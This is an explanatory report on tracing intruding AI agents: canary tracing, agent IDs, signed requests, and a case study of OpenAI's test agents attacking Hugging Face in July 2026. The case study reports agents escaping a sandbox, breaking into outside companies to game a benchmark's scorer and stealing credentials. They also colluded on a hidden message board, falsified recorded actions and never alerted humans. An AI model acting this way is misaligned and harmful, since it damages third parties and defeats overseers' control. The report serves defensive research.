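Identifying an intruder as an AI model could also change how much weight an analyst gives to a technique profile. Suppose an intruder's methods match those of Lazarus, but its writing shows that it is a widely available AI model. Anyone with access to that model could have told it to imitate Lazarus, so the match is weaker evidence of Lazarus's involvement than it would be if the intruder were human. Lazarus can't be ruled out, though, because it could be using the model itself.

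### Whether attribution still matters

Practitioners disagree about how much effort attribution deserves. In IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*, Alon Noy, who runs the security company Astelia, suggests that AI-assisted attacks may shift attention towards detection and prevention. *Synthetic APTs* offers some support for this. Balassone and colleagues found that changing the passwords on security tools before the attack was the most effective defence on the enterprise network, and that it helped regardless of which group the agent was imitating.

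Noy still thinks companies and governments need to know who attacked them to decide how to respond, and compares this to finding the culprit in any other crime. Tim Chang of the technology company Thales adds that knowing who the attacker is can help a security team anticipate the attacker's next move. This would help less if the attacker were a common AI model with a borrowed profile, because its next move would depend on instructions the team could not see.

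Sherrod DeGrippo of Unit 42, the threat intelligence team at Palo Alto Networks, argues that attribution will always matter but that its methods may have to change. Joe Saunders of RunSafe Security is more worried about false flags, which used to require a lot of expertise. He expects AI to help attackers copy another group's style, language and choice of infrastructure, and change their methods faster than defenders can follow. Chang points out that defenders can also use AI to find patterns in traffic that people would miss.

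Errors in attribution matter most for governments, which use attribution to justify sanctions, criminal charges and diplomatic protests. A government that wrongly blames Lazarus for a break-in could punish North Korea for something it did not do, whereas a company that makes the same mistake may still fix the weakness that let the intruder in.

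## Tests of tracing an agent to the account that runs it

Even if investigators work out which model an intruding agent runs on, every customer of that model's provider is still a suspect. To stop the agent or question its operator, somebody has to find the account behind it. Chocron and colleagues argue that this is hard because the evidence is split between the victim and the model provider. The victim sees what the agent does but not which account runs it. The provider sees the account and every model call but not what those calls led to on other people's machines, so it may hold a full log of an attack without knowing that the attack did any harm.

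Other evidence seldom links an agent to the account that runs it. An internet address often leads only to a hosting company or a proxy, which relays other people's traffic. The agent's account on a website may be a throwaway with no visible link to the account at the provider. A court can order a provider to hand over records, but investigators first have to identify the provider and roughly which session they need. Hugging Face faced this problem after it contained the attack of July 2026.

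### How canary tracing works

An agent has to read things on the victim's system, and its harness passes much of what it reads to the model. If the victim plants a distinctive marker, called a canary, where the agent will read it, the marker may appear in the model provider's log next to the account running the agent. A watermark is instead a hidden pattern in a model's output, which can show which model wrote a text but not which customer asked for it.

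A lexical canary is an exact string of characters, such as a random code or an unusual file name. Any passage long enough to be unique among the sessions the provider searches will do, so a victim that kept a copy of what the agent read might be able to trace the agent without having planted anything. Exact matching can fail, though, because a voice agent may mishear a reference number, or a web agent may summarise a page before it reaches the model.

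A semantic canary is a property of the content's meaning, style or structure, such as a caller's anger or a page's resemblance to a library catalogue. It can survive a summary or a translation because the provider detects it with a classifier instead of searching for particular words. Many callers are angry, though, so one property is not enough to identify an account, and the investigator has to plant a combination.

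If the firm in the deleted-script example wanted to know who runs the third system, it would report the incident to an investigator with the authority to request a trace. Chocron and colleagues would limit these requests to parties with proper standing, under a clear legal process, and keep a record of each one.

The investigator lists suitable canaries, based on what the agent reads and what it must keep intact to do its job. The investigator then chooses some at random and keeps the choice secret. On the firm's server, one canary could be a new file with a unique name in the folder the third system has already visited. If the agent doesn't come back and read the folder, the canary provides no evidence, but it doesn't implicate anyone else either. An agent that answers messages or phone calls is easier to trace because the investigator can contact it.

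An alert on the folder shows when the agent reads the canary. If that happens at 03:40 the next night, the investigator might ask each participating provider to search from 03:38 to 03:42, to allow for delays and clock differences. The investigator also specifies how many of the canaries a session must contain to count as a match.

The provider checks every session that was active in that period and ranks those that reach the threshold. The investigator does not see the other sessions. After reviewing the matches, the provider can warn the operator, slow down or suspend the account, or give the results to the investigator. If the third system turns out to be a developer's coding assistant, a warning may be enough.

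A successful trace could also help show what the agent was trying to do. The session log holds what the harness sent to the model, which would normally include the operator's instructions. If the operator had told the agent to free disk space, an accident would be by far the most likely explanation for the deleted script. The log would be less helpful if the operator had lied to the model about the purpose of the task.

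### The chance of a false match

A long random code is very unlikely to appear in anyone else's session, but semantic canaries often occur by chance. Suppose the list contains *n* properties, the investigator plants *k* of them, and a match requires at least *m*. If the classifier finds *f* of the *n* properties in an innocent session, the probability of a false match is

Σ C(*f*, *x*) × C(*n* − *f*, *k* − *x*) / C(*n*, *k*), summed over *x* from *m* to *k*

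where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, or 0 if *b* is larger than *a*. The formula relies on the investigator having chosen the canaries at random.

In the tests on intrusion agents, the list had 28 properties. In the main setting, seven were planted and a match required at least five of them. The classifier found 6.3 properties in the average unmarked session, so *f* is roughly 6. There are 1,184,040 ways to choose seven properties from 28. Of these, 1,386 include exactly five of the six properties in the session, and 22 include all six. The probability of a false match is therefore 1,408/1,184,040, or about 0.12%.

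Chocron and colleagues measured a rate of 3.8%, about 30 times higher. The main reason is probably that sessions differ a lot. For a session with 12 of the properties, the formula gives 9.3%, so a small number of such sessions can produce most of the false matches. An investigator using only the average would badly underestimate how many innocent accounts a search might match.

### Results in three settings

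The researchers tested agents that hold conversations, agents that read web pages and agents that break into websites. The table shows results for semantic canaries when the operator did not try to remove them. The last row comes from a later round of tests than the first three.

| Setting | Canaries planted | Canaries required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
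| Chats | 20 | 7 | about 100% | about 1% |
| Forum threads | 20 | 13 | about 73% | about 1% |
| Web pages | 5 | 3 | nearly 100% | about 0% |
| Intrusion exercises | 7 | 5 | 100% | 3.8% |

For the chats, a small language model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote both sides of each conversation and then rewrote the human side to include the canaries. Detection of lexical canaries was close to 100%, with hardly any false matches. The test of semantic canaries was less realistic, because the human side had only six messages and each had to carry more than three canaries. A later round used only three to nine canaries per conversation and still detected nearly every marked conversation when only a few matches were required.

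Forum threads were harder because they were longer, which gave unrelated threads more chances to match. Raising the threshold to 13 cut false matches to about 1%, but the search then missed around a quarter of the marked threads.

The web tests used 10,000 public pages. Ordinary page-cleaning software left lexical canaries in the visible text almost intact but often removed canaries in the page's hidden code. More than 60% of the lexical canaries survived even when a language model extracted only the important content. Semantic canaries produced practically no false matches among about 7,000 unmarked documents. A sample of that size cannot rule out a true rate of around one in 2,300, which could matter to a provider with many customers.

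In the intrusion tests, an agent running on Qwen 3.5-9B attempted 15 exercises on websites built for the purpose. The researchers measured false matches on 150 unmarked sessions. They disclose that they chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing the results. A stricter setting also found 100% of the marked sessions and halved the false matches to 1.9%. The detection rates move in steps of about 3 percentage points, which suggests only around 32 marked sessions. The unmarked sessions were also attempts at the same exercises, whereas a provider's logs would contain all kinds of work, so the rate of false matches could be quite different in practice.

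Even a low false-match rate can produce a long list. If 10,000 sessions were active in the search period, a rate of 1% would give about 100 false matches and a rate of 3.8% about 380, plus one correct match. Chocron and colleagues treat the result as a ranked list for staff to review. The victim could help by supplying its telemetry, since the right session should contain the same commands at the same times. A lexical canary, if it survived, would make most of this review unnecessary.

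A provider only has to search the sessions that were active in the chosen period, not its whole archive, so the amount of computation depends on how many there were. The researchers timed searches for lexical canaries in sets of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions. Searching the stored tokens, the words or parts of words that models process, was about twice as fast as searching the text character by character. To find semantic canaries, the provider has to run a classifier on every session in the period, using either the text or a temporary record of the model's internal activity.

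These tests show that a provider could find a canary once the agent had read it. They provide less evidence about whether the firm could get the agent to read it, because the researchers mostly controlled the conversation, page or exercise in front of the agent. The researchers acknowledge that they did not fully test canaries planted in advance for an agent whose next move is uncertain, which is the situation the firm would be in.

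### The cost of removing canaries

An operator hiding from investigators may try to remove the canaries before they reach the provider. The main result of the tests is that this can also make the agent worse at its task, because the investigator can put canaries in material the agent needs. In one set of intrusion exercises with lexical canaries, the agent succeeded in 23 of 45 attempts normally and in 4 of 45 when its operator tried to remove the canaries.

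The loss was smaller with semantic canaries, where success fell from 42% to 31% in one comparison. Some later comparisons had as few as 28 sessions in each group, and success rates varied widely even when nobody was removing anything. They were 46% with no canaries, 50% with three and 21% with five, so it is hard to say how much of the loss came from the removal, or how much the loss would deter a determined operator.

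### Identification that agents carry willingly

Canary tracing begins after an agent has attracted suspicion, but agents could instead identify themselves from the start. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and letting anyone who deals with that instance look up information about it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes several levels of detail for an identifier, which could show only that some agent was involved or could link an action to a specific agent and to its user, developer and deployer.

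According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), IDs would let people act against the specific agent causing harm, much as an operating system can stop one program by its process ID. If the third system had carried an ID, the firm could have stopped it without locking everyone else out of the maintenance account. But the paper warns that someone could steal an agent's ID, and that attackers could use IDs to single out agents and their users.

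An ID also has to work outside the organisation that issued it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. A global ID could point back to a local one, so that the agent's home organisation could confirm that the agent exists. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours IDs made unique by cryptography, which need no central registry. Its formal definitions were still unfinished in October 2026, and general IDs for agents are still mostly proposals.

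Signed web requests are much further along. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out a method for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The company that runs an agent keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes that address. The website fetches the public key to check the signature.

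A cryptographic signature identifies an agent more reliably than the usual clues. Anyone can copy the short text in which software names itself, and an IP address on a cloud platform may belong to the platform, a customer or a customer's customer. A signature is hard to forge without the private key, and it lets a website recognise the same agent on its next visit, even if the agent has moved to another server.

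The signature proves only that someone holding a key published at that web address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission for what it is doing. An agent can abandon its web address and set up another. Meunier and Major designed the method for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026), from a company that sells protection against bots, points out that a verified agent may still do things a website does not want.

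Companies began adopting signatures before the standard was ready. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, added them to its programme for verified bots on 1 July 2025, according to Crawlbase (2026). Only one of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index signed its requests at the end of that year. According to the security company CHEQ, Shopify announced in May 2026 that it was signing its bots' requests, and Google began doing the same in June. *web-bot-auth* lists Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel as already checking signatures.

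Work on the standard has been slower. The IETF set up a working group in October 2025, and according to *web-bot-auth*, the group was due to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April 2026. Crawlbase says the protocol was still an individual proposal on 18 August. By 1 September the working group had adopted it as a draft, but the IETF had not approved it.

A website could eventually refuse unsigned automated requests, if it could tell which requests were automated. That would pressure honest operators to sign. It would do little against an intruder that breaks into a server with a stolen password, because the signatures cover only web requests and the intruder has no reason to sign.

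### The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity

A public dispute in August 2025 shows how hard it can be to identify who is behind automated traffic, even when the suspected company is known. Perplexity runs an AI search engine that reads websites to answer questions. Some of Cloudflare's customers had blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, the programs it openly uses to collect pages. They had used firewalls and robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should not access. These customers complained that Perplexity was still getting their content.

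Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) accuses Perplexity of disguising its visits to websites. By Cloudflare's account, Perplexity's crawler first identified itself by name, but when a site blocked it, further visits came with different identifying text and from different networks. Cloudflare also tested this by setting up new decoy websites that nobody had a reason to visit and telling all automated visitors to stay out. When it asked Perplexity's search engine about the sites, the answers included details of their content.

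The decoys worked somewhat like canaries. If the details existed only on those sites, Perplexity must have obtained them from there, directly or indirectly. The evidence appeared in Perplexity's own answers, so Cloudflare did not need its logs. The victim of an intrusion would seldom have such evidence, because an intruder does not usually answer questions about what it has read.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misattributed the traffic. It said 3 to 6 million daily requests that Cloudflare blamed on it were unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out web browsers to AI agents. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only occasionally, and that its own agents fetched pages only when a user's question called for them.

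The decoy test is good evidence that Perplexity obtained content from sites that prohibited automated visits. It is weaker evidence that Perplexity made the millions of other requests, because many customers can use the same rented browsers and their visits may look alike. The test is also compatible with Perplexity's point about user requests, since Cloudflare had asked Perplexity about the sites. The two companies disagree over whether fetching a page for a user should count as crawling.

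Signatures might have helped with the misattributed traffic. The draft by Meunier and Major allows one request to carry several signatures, and one of its examples involves a remote browser. If the browser company and its customer both signed, a website could tell one customer's visits from another's. But a customer that wanted to hide could simply not sign. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the traffic it considered disguised, although the two companies had not agreed on whose traffic it was.

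### Limits and the cost to privacy

Canary tracing cannot find an operator who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. Chocron and colleagues expect the method to remain useful because even sophisticated attackers have relied on hosted models, which tend to be more capable. That argument will weaken if open-weight models become good enough for the same work.

Even when an agent can be traced to an account, the account holder may not be the attacker. The trace would lead to the rightful owner of a stolen account, who may know nothing about the attack, or to the honest operator of a hijacked agent. In both cases the provider could still stop the session, which is most urgent, but punishing the account holder would be a mistake. If an agent reaches its model through a reseller, the trace might lead only to the reseller, which would have to search its own records.

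Tracing also depends on the provider agreeing to search, and a provider in another country might ignore the request. An investigator may not know which provider to ask. If no match is found, the agent may be running on private hardware or through a provider that refused to search, or it may never have read the canary. If an attack is spread across several accounts or providers, investigators would need several successful traces, and somebody would have to combine the results.

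Every search intrudes on privacy, because the provider has to examine sessions unrelated to the incident. If the provider runs the search internally, the investigator does not read those sessions, but the provider's staff may still look at the false matches. If the investigator sends the request to five providers with 10,000 active sessions each, a false-match rate of 1% would flag about 500 innocent sessions for review. Searching a shorter period would reduce that number but might miss the right session.

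The method could also expose people whose agents have done nothing wrong. A company could plant canaries on its own website to find out which journalist or competitor was researching it with an agent. Chocron and colleagues recognise the risk of surveillance and retaliation, and want the provider to review each request before identifying anyone. But the provider usually cannot see what happened on the victim's system, so it would have to judge the request largely on what the investigator told it.

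## A documented case: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Hugging Face did not trace them. OpenAI discovered the connection a week after the intrusion ended, while it was investigating something else. Both companies then published their findings, and outside researchers read the agents' transcripts. This makes it possible to check a defender's conclusions about an unidentified intruder against the intruder's own records.

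### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

Users upload datasets to Hugging Face, and its servers process them. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, malicious datasets caused some of these servers to disclose files and run an intruder's commands. The intruder collected credentials and spread to several groups of servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, which had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company said it had removed the intruder and informed law enforcement.

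The agents were running on OpenAI's models, inside OpenAI, which had switched off some safeguards for a test. Hugging Face did not know which model they used. It suggested either a jailbroken hosted model, meaning one that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safety rules, or an open-weight model with no restrictions. As in the earlier example with three suspects, the list did not include the true explanation. Hugging Face was closer about the harness, which it thought looked like one for security research. It did not suggest a motive in the disclosure.

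### An AI defence, and models that refused to help

Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion through a language model that sorts its security alerts, when several related alerts together exposed the attack. The company has praised this system, but the dates suggest that the response was slow. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents went from running commands on one server to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours, between Saturday and early Sunday. Hugging Face wrote the following Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. By comparison, AI defenders on the cyber ranges described earlier detected attackers within about two hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day, which may mean that nobody saw the first ones over the weekend.

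The company then had to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. It used language-model agents to build a timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimated that this took hours instead of days. Its disclosure does not include an error rate for the analysis.

Hugging Face first tried to do this work with leading commercial models. It had to send them large amounts of real attack code and commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The attacking agents had no such restrictions. A request to explain malicious code can look the same whether it comes from an attacker or from the victim, so the providers also faced the problem of inferring a goal from behaviour.

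The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one, although it says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. A small firm without the hardware would find this advice harder to follow.

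Providers could instead approve defenders in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security teams access to its models for this kind of work, but only after the attack. A company that first applies during an intrusion may not get access in time.

### How the two investigations met

OpenAI had received warnings before the intrusion began. It was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to install software only through an internal store called Artifactory.

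On 27 June a monitoring tool detected unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using Artifactory to exchange messages, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded Artifactory and put it out of action. The next day, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood why the messages mattered. Within days, agents used another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

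When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI. OpenAI's later technical report gives 17 July, which is probably more reliable.

On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its own systems. Nothing yet connected them with Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two of them in response to the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder had been running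 on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

OpenAI operated the agents, provided their model and had the transcripts of what they did. It still took a week after the intrusion ended to connect the agents to it, and did so only because they had also attacked OpenAI and left stolen credentials where its staff would find them. Chocron and colleagues describe this gap between provider and victim.

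The server address would have been weak evidence by itself. An unrelated intruder could have broken into OpenAI's server and attacked from there, just as these agents attacked through other companies' machines. Schneier (2026) suggests in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the incident would have become an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. A government that retaliated could have been responding to a badly contained test rather than a deliberate attack.

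Accounts also differ on when the attack started. Fortune (2026) gives 9 July, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's servers to 11–13 July. The earlier date matches the first action that Hugging Face recovered. According to an extract in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, a separate environment for running programs. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The agents spent only about two and a half days of that time inside Hugging Face, so the first two days were preparation.

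### What the agents were after

In a technical report on 27 July, Hugging Face concluded that the intruder had been trying to cheat on a test. This fits well with the report's finding, quoted by Schneier, that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or another security benchmark, CyberGym. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the report, said in Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

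But Hugging Face did not reach this conclusion from the agents' behaviour alone. Six days earlier, OpenAI had announced that its models were looking for solutions to ExploitGym, and OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's report. Hugging Face may have suspected a motive before then, but it had not published one. The evidence fitted the right explanation once somebody had supplied it, but this case does not establish whether a defender could have found it alone.

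The transcripts led to a more specific answer. On 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked, and that stealing answers was less important to them. It was written by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

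The researchers looked at 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined. A language model read the agents' reasoning and recorded every motive it found, so one agent could have several.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
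| Useful credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the model labeled that motive as the scorer for about 60% of agents and as solutions or records for about 30%.

Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how OpenAI generated the flags, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject any flag that an agent had not obtained through the intended weakness. They hoped to find the scorer's code, or records of earlier tests, at Hugging Face. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not reject flags in this way, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they knew how to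 generate.

The attack therefore depended on a false belief about a test at another company. Nobody could have learned this from Hugging Face's logs. The agents also had an unusual reason to cheat, because many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed.

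"Cheating on a test" describes both motives, so Hugging Face was broadly right, but the difference could have affected what a defender expected next. An intruder looking for answers might leave once it had the benchmark files, while one trying to understand the scorer would have more reason to search source code and internal systems. These agents downloaded benchmark files on 12 July and were still getting into Hugging Face's source code the next day, although different agents may have been responsible for each.

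OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day as the independent one, still says that the agents were looking for solutions. The evidence does not completely settle what they were looking for. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the motives in detail, and an agent might want records of earlier attempts either to copy an answer or to study the scoring. It is hard to assign a single goal to the agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, even with its reasoning written out, because it had only a vague hope that old logs might contain something new.

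### How many agents there were

The published accounts count different things.

| Source of the count | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 27 July | Intruders | One agent |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Models | Two |
| Wijk and colleagues | Agents taking part in the attack | About 700 |
| Wijk and colleagues | Agents on the message board | About 1,200 |
| Wijk and colleagues | Agents launched in the tests | Tens of thousands |

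Hugging Face had noticed in July that the intruder used a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, but described it as a single agent. The agents shared stolen credentials and worked through some of the same outside machines, so they would have been hard to tell apart. The figure of 700 also includes agents that only helped, for example by looking for exposed credentials, and some of these may never have connected to Hugging Face.

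If copies that share a goal count as one actor, as Arbel and colleagues propose, "one agent" is a defensible description. But each agent also had its own test to pass, and the agents sometimes interfered with each other. The number of agents made little difference to some defensive measures, since cancelling a password locks out everyone who uses it, but it mattered more for interpreting the log. Fortune reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Wijk and colleagues found little evidence that the agents tried to mislead people, so some of what Hugging Face first thought were decoys may have been failed attempts by different agents.

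Identifying the model would also have been difficult. About 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased model, which OpenAI had built to be unusually persistent and never intended to sell. Nobody outside OpenAI would have had samples of its output for training the classifiers described earlier.

The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face could have experimented with the public version of that model, but the public version would probably have behaved differently. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, adding the instructions and harness from its commercial products could make attacks on outside infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

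### How the agents treated one another

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main message board. It had decided that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same software store, and left a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

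The agents soon began to delegate work. About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and the new agent went on to send hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues chose 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from the new agent, directly or through others. Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face.

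Some assignments went against the interests of the agents that accepted them. Coordinators looked for agents with little computing budget left and asked them to run experiments that would reveal more about the scorer but probably ruin their own tests. One agent agreed, then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another reminded it of its promise and argued that it had nothing to lose, since it had already seen its flag and the scorer would reject it anyway. The reluctant agent seems to have run the experiment.

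Agents tried to avoid interfering with one another by claiming ownership of jobs, asking others to hold off and vetoing plans. This often worked, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step. Another found that its files had changed even though it had asked everyone to leave them alone, and it could not tell whether the change was careless or malicious.

On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody had intended. Agents then started to sign important messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. Their signatures had the same limits as the signatures on web requests, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

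Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase joined the attack, although many wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues describe only one that refused altogether because it considered the activity malicious. The others that stayed out may have been busy. Another agent decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

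The agent that found the first working credentials and uploaded the first malicious dataset also vetoed another agent's proposal to email a researcher and ask for access to private data. It called the plan social engineering, meaning manipulation of a person. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

Training probably contributed to this cooperation. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and found that some had also learned to use improvised channels. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, with similar tasks and a common obstacle, the scorer. The case is therefore weak evidence about how agents from different developers, or with opposed aims, would treat one another.

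### How the attack ended

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but most had already stopped. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, went silent together. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control shut them down, but do not know what it was.

Hugging Face's daily figures, given in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, show the same decline. The number of recovered actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The lockout still mattered, because the remaining agents had altered a private store of source code that day. But Hugging Face had a much smaller attack to stop than it would have had on 11 July.

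The defender had not known who the intruder was, and the intruding agents did not necessarily realise that a defender was acting against them. One thought its access had expired. Another received an error, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. A third told the others that its credential no longer worked.

### The companies in between

The agents reached Hugging Face through services that belonged to neither side. From 9 to 13 July, they stored stolen credentials and other data in an account at a company that OpenAI identifies only as Organization 1. The account's owner had no part in the attack, but somebody had left the account's credentials exposed on the internet. To the company, the activity could have looked like the owner using the account.

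The agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal said that they had not compromised its own platform. However, the agents had broken into JFrog's own product, in the form of OpenAI's copy of Artifactory. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog, in its next release, credited OpenAI staff with finding eight security flaws.

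By OpenAI's count in July, the agents had entered four accounts on four outside services during the incident. The agents had only read data in two of those accounts. They had also used public text-sharing and screenshot websites, without breaking into them.

Hugging Face asked Modal to shut the agents out instead of striking back at the machine attacking it. A counterattack could have disabled an innocent customer's application, much as in the hospital server example. The intermediaries' systems also held useful evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from logs on a code sandbox, and the storage account at Organization 1 helped connect its investigation with OpenAI's.

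### How far to trust the investigation

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's cooperation. Within days, Fortune reported that AI executives were demanding a fuller explanation, and OpenAI promised a technical report. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour.

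Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They started with about 80 transcripts, and after the second visit their collection still covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied enough to bring the total to about 1,300. The researchers then had an AI look for the agent that had posted each of 100 randomly chosen messages. It found the exact action for 93 of them and probably the right agent for six more. This is good evidence that the final collection was nearly complete for the main message board.

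OpenAI and the researchers agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the evidence came from the last week of that period. The investigation did not cover the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The researchers could not run the unreleased model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

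The three researchers had far too much material to read, so they relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, using about $400,000 worth of free access. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. Until the third visit, the researchers thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project, when it was part of an agent's name. Agents had also falsified some recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small tests that were easy to spot, but the researchers could have missed subtler changes.

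OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. The researchers' private report to the company contained over 100 passages of the agents' original reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

Critics objected that an investigation on these terms was not independent. OpenAI controlled the scope and the redactions, and could refuse to invite the same researchers next time. Some critics wanted outside investigators to have powers like those of official air-accident investigators. Critics also thought it unsafe to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, since a model that had cooperated with the attackers might conceal what they had done. Wijk and colleagues accept that they could not rule this out, but say they could not have studied so much material in the time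 available without AI.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They worried that a harsh experience would discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and they admit that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their conclusions and think the investigation set a good precedent.

The footnote partly concedes the critics' point. But the researchers published an account of the motive that differed from OpenAI's, and revealed that hundreds of its agents had attacked another company together. OpenAI's influence is therefore a bigger problem for the questions it left out. For example, the public has little information about how training produced the behaviour beyond the company's own report.

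## Other AI intruders seen in real networks

Security companies and model providers have described several other AI agents that broke into real networks or tried to. They seldom have records from both sides, as the investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion eventually did, so most of their accounts leave open which model the agent ran on, who operated it or what it was for.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

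Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The intruders used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

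People chose the targets, and their harness split each attack into small jobs for groups of Claude agents. The agents surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data they took. People approved the move from surveying to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

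Anthropic knew that an AI was involved because the requests were in its own logs, but it had to infer how closely people were directing the AI. At the busiest times, the agents carried out several operations a second. They also took in far more data than they wrote out, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. This is good evidence that nobody was entering the commands by hand. The 80–90% figure is less certain because Anthropic does not show its calculation.

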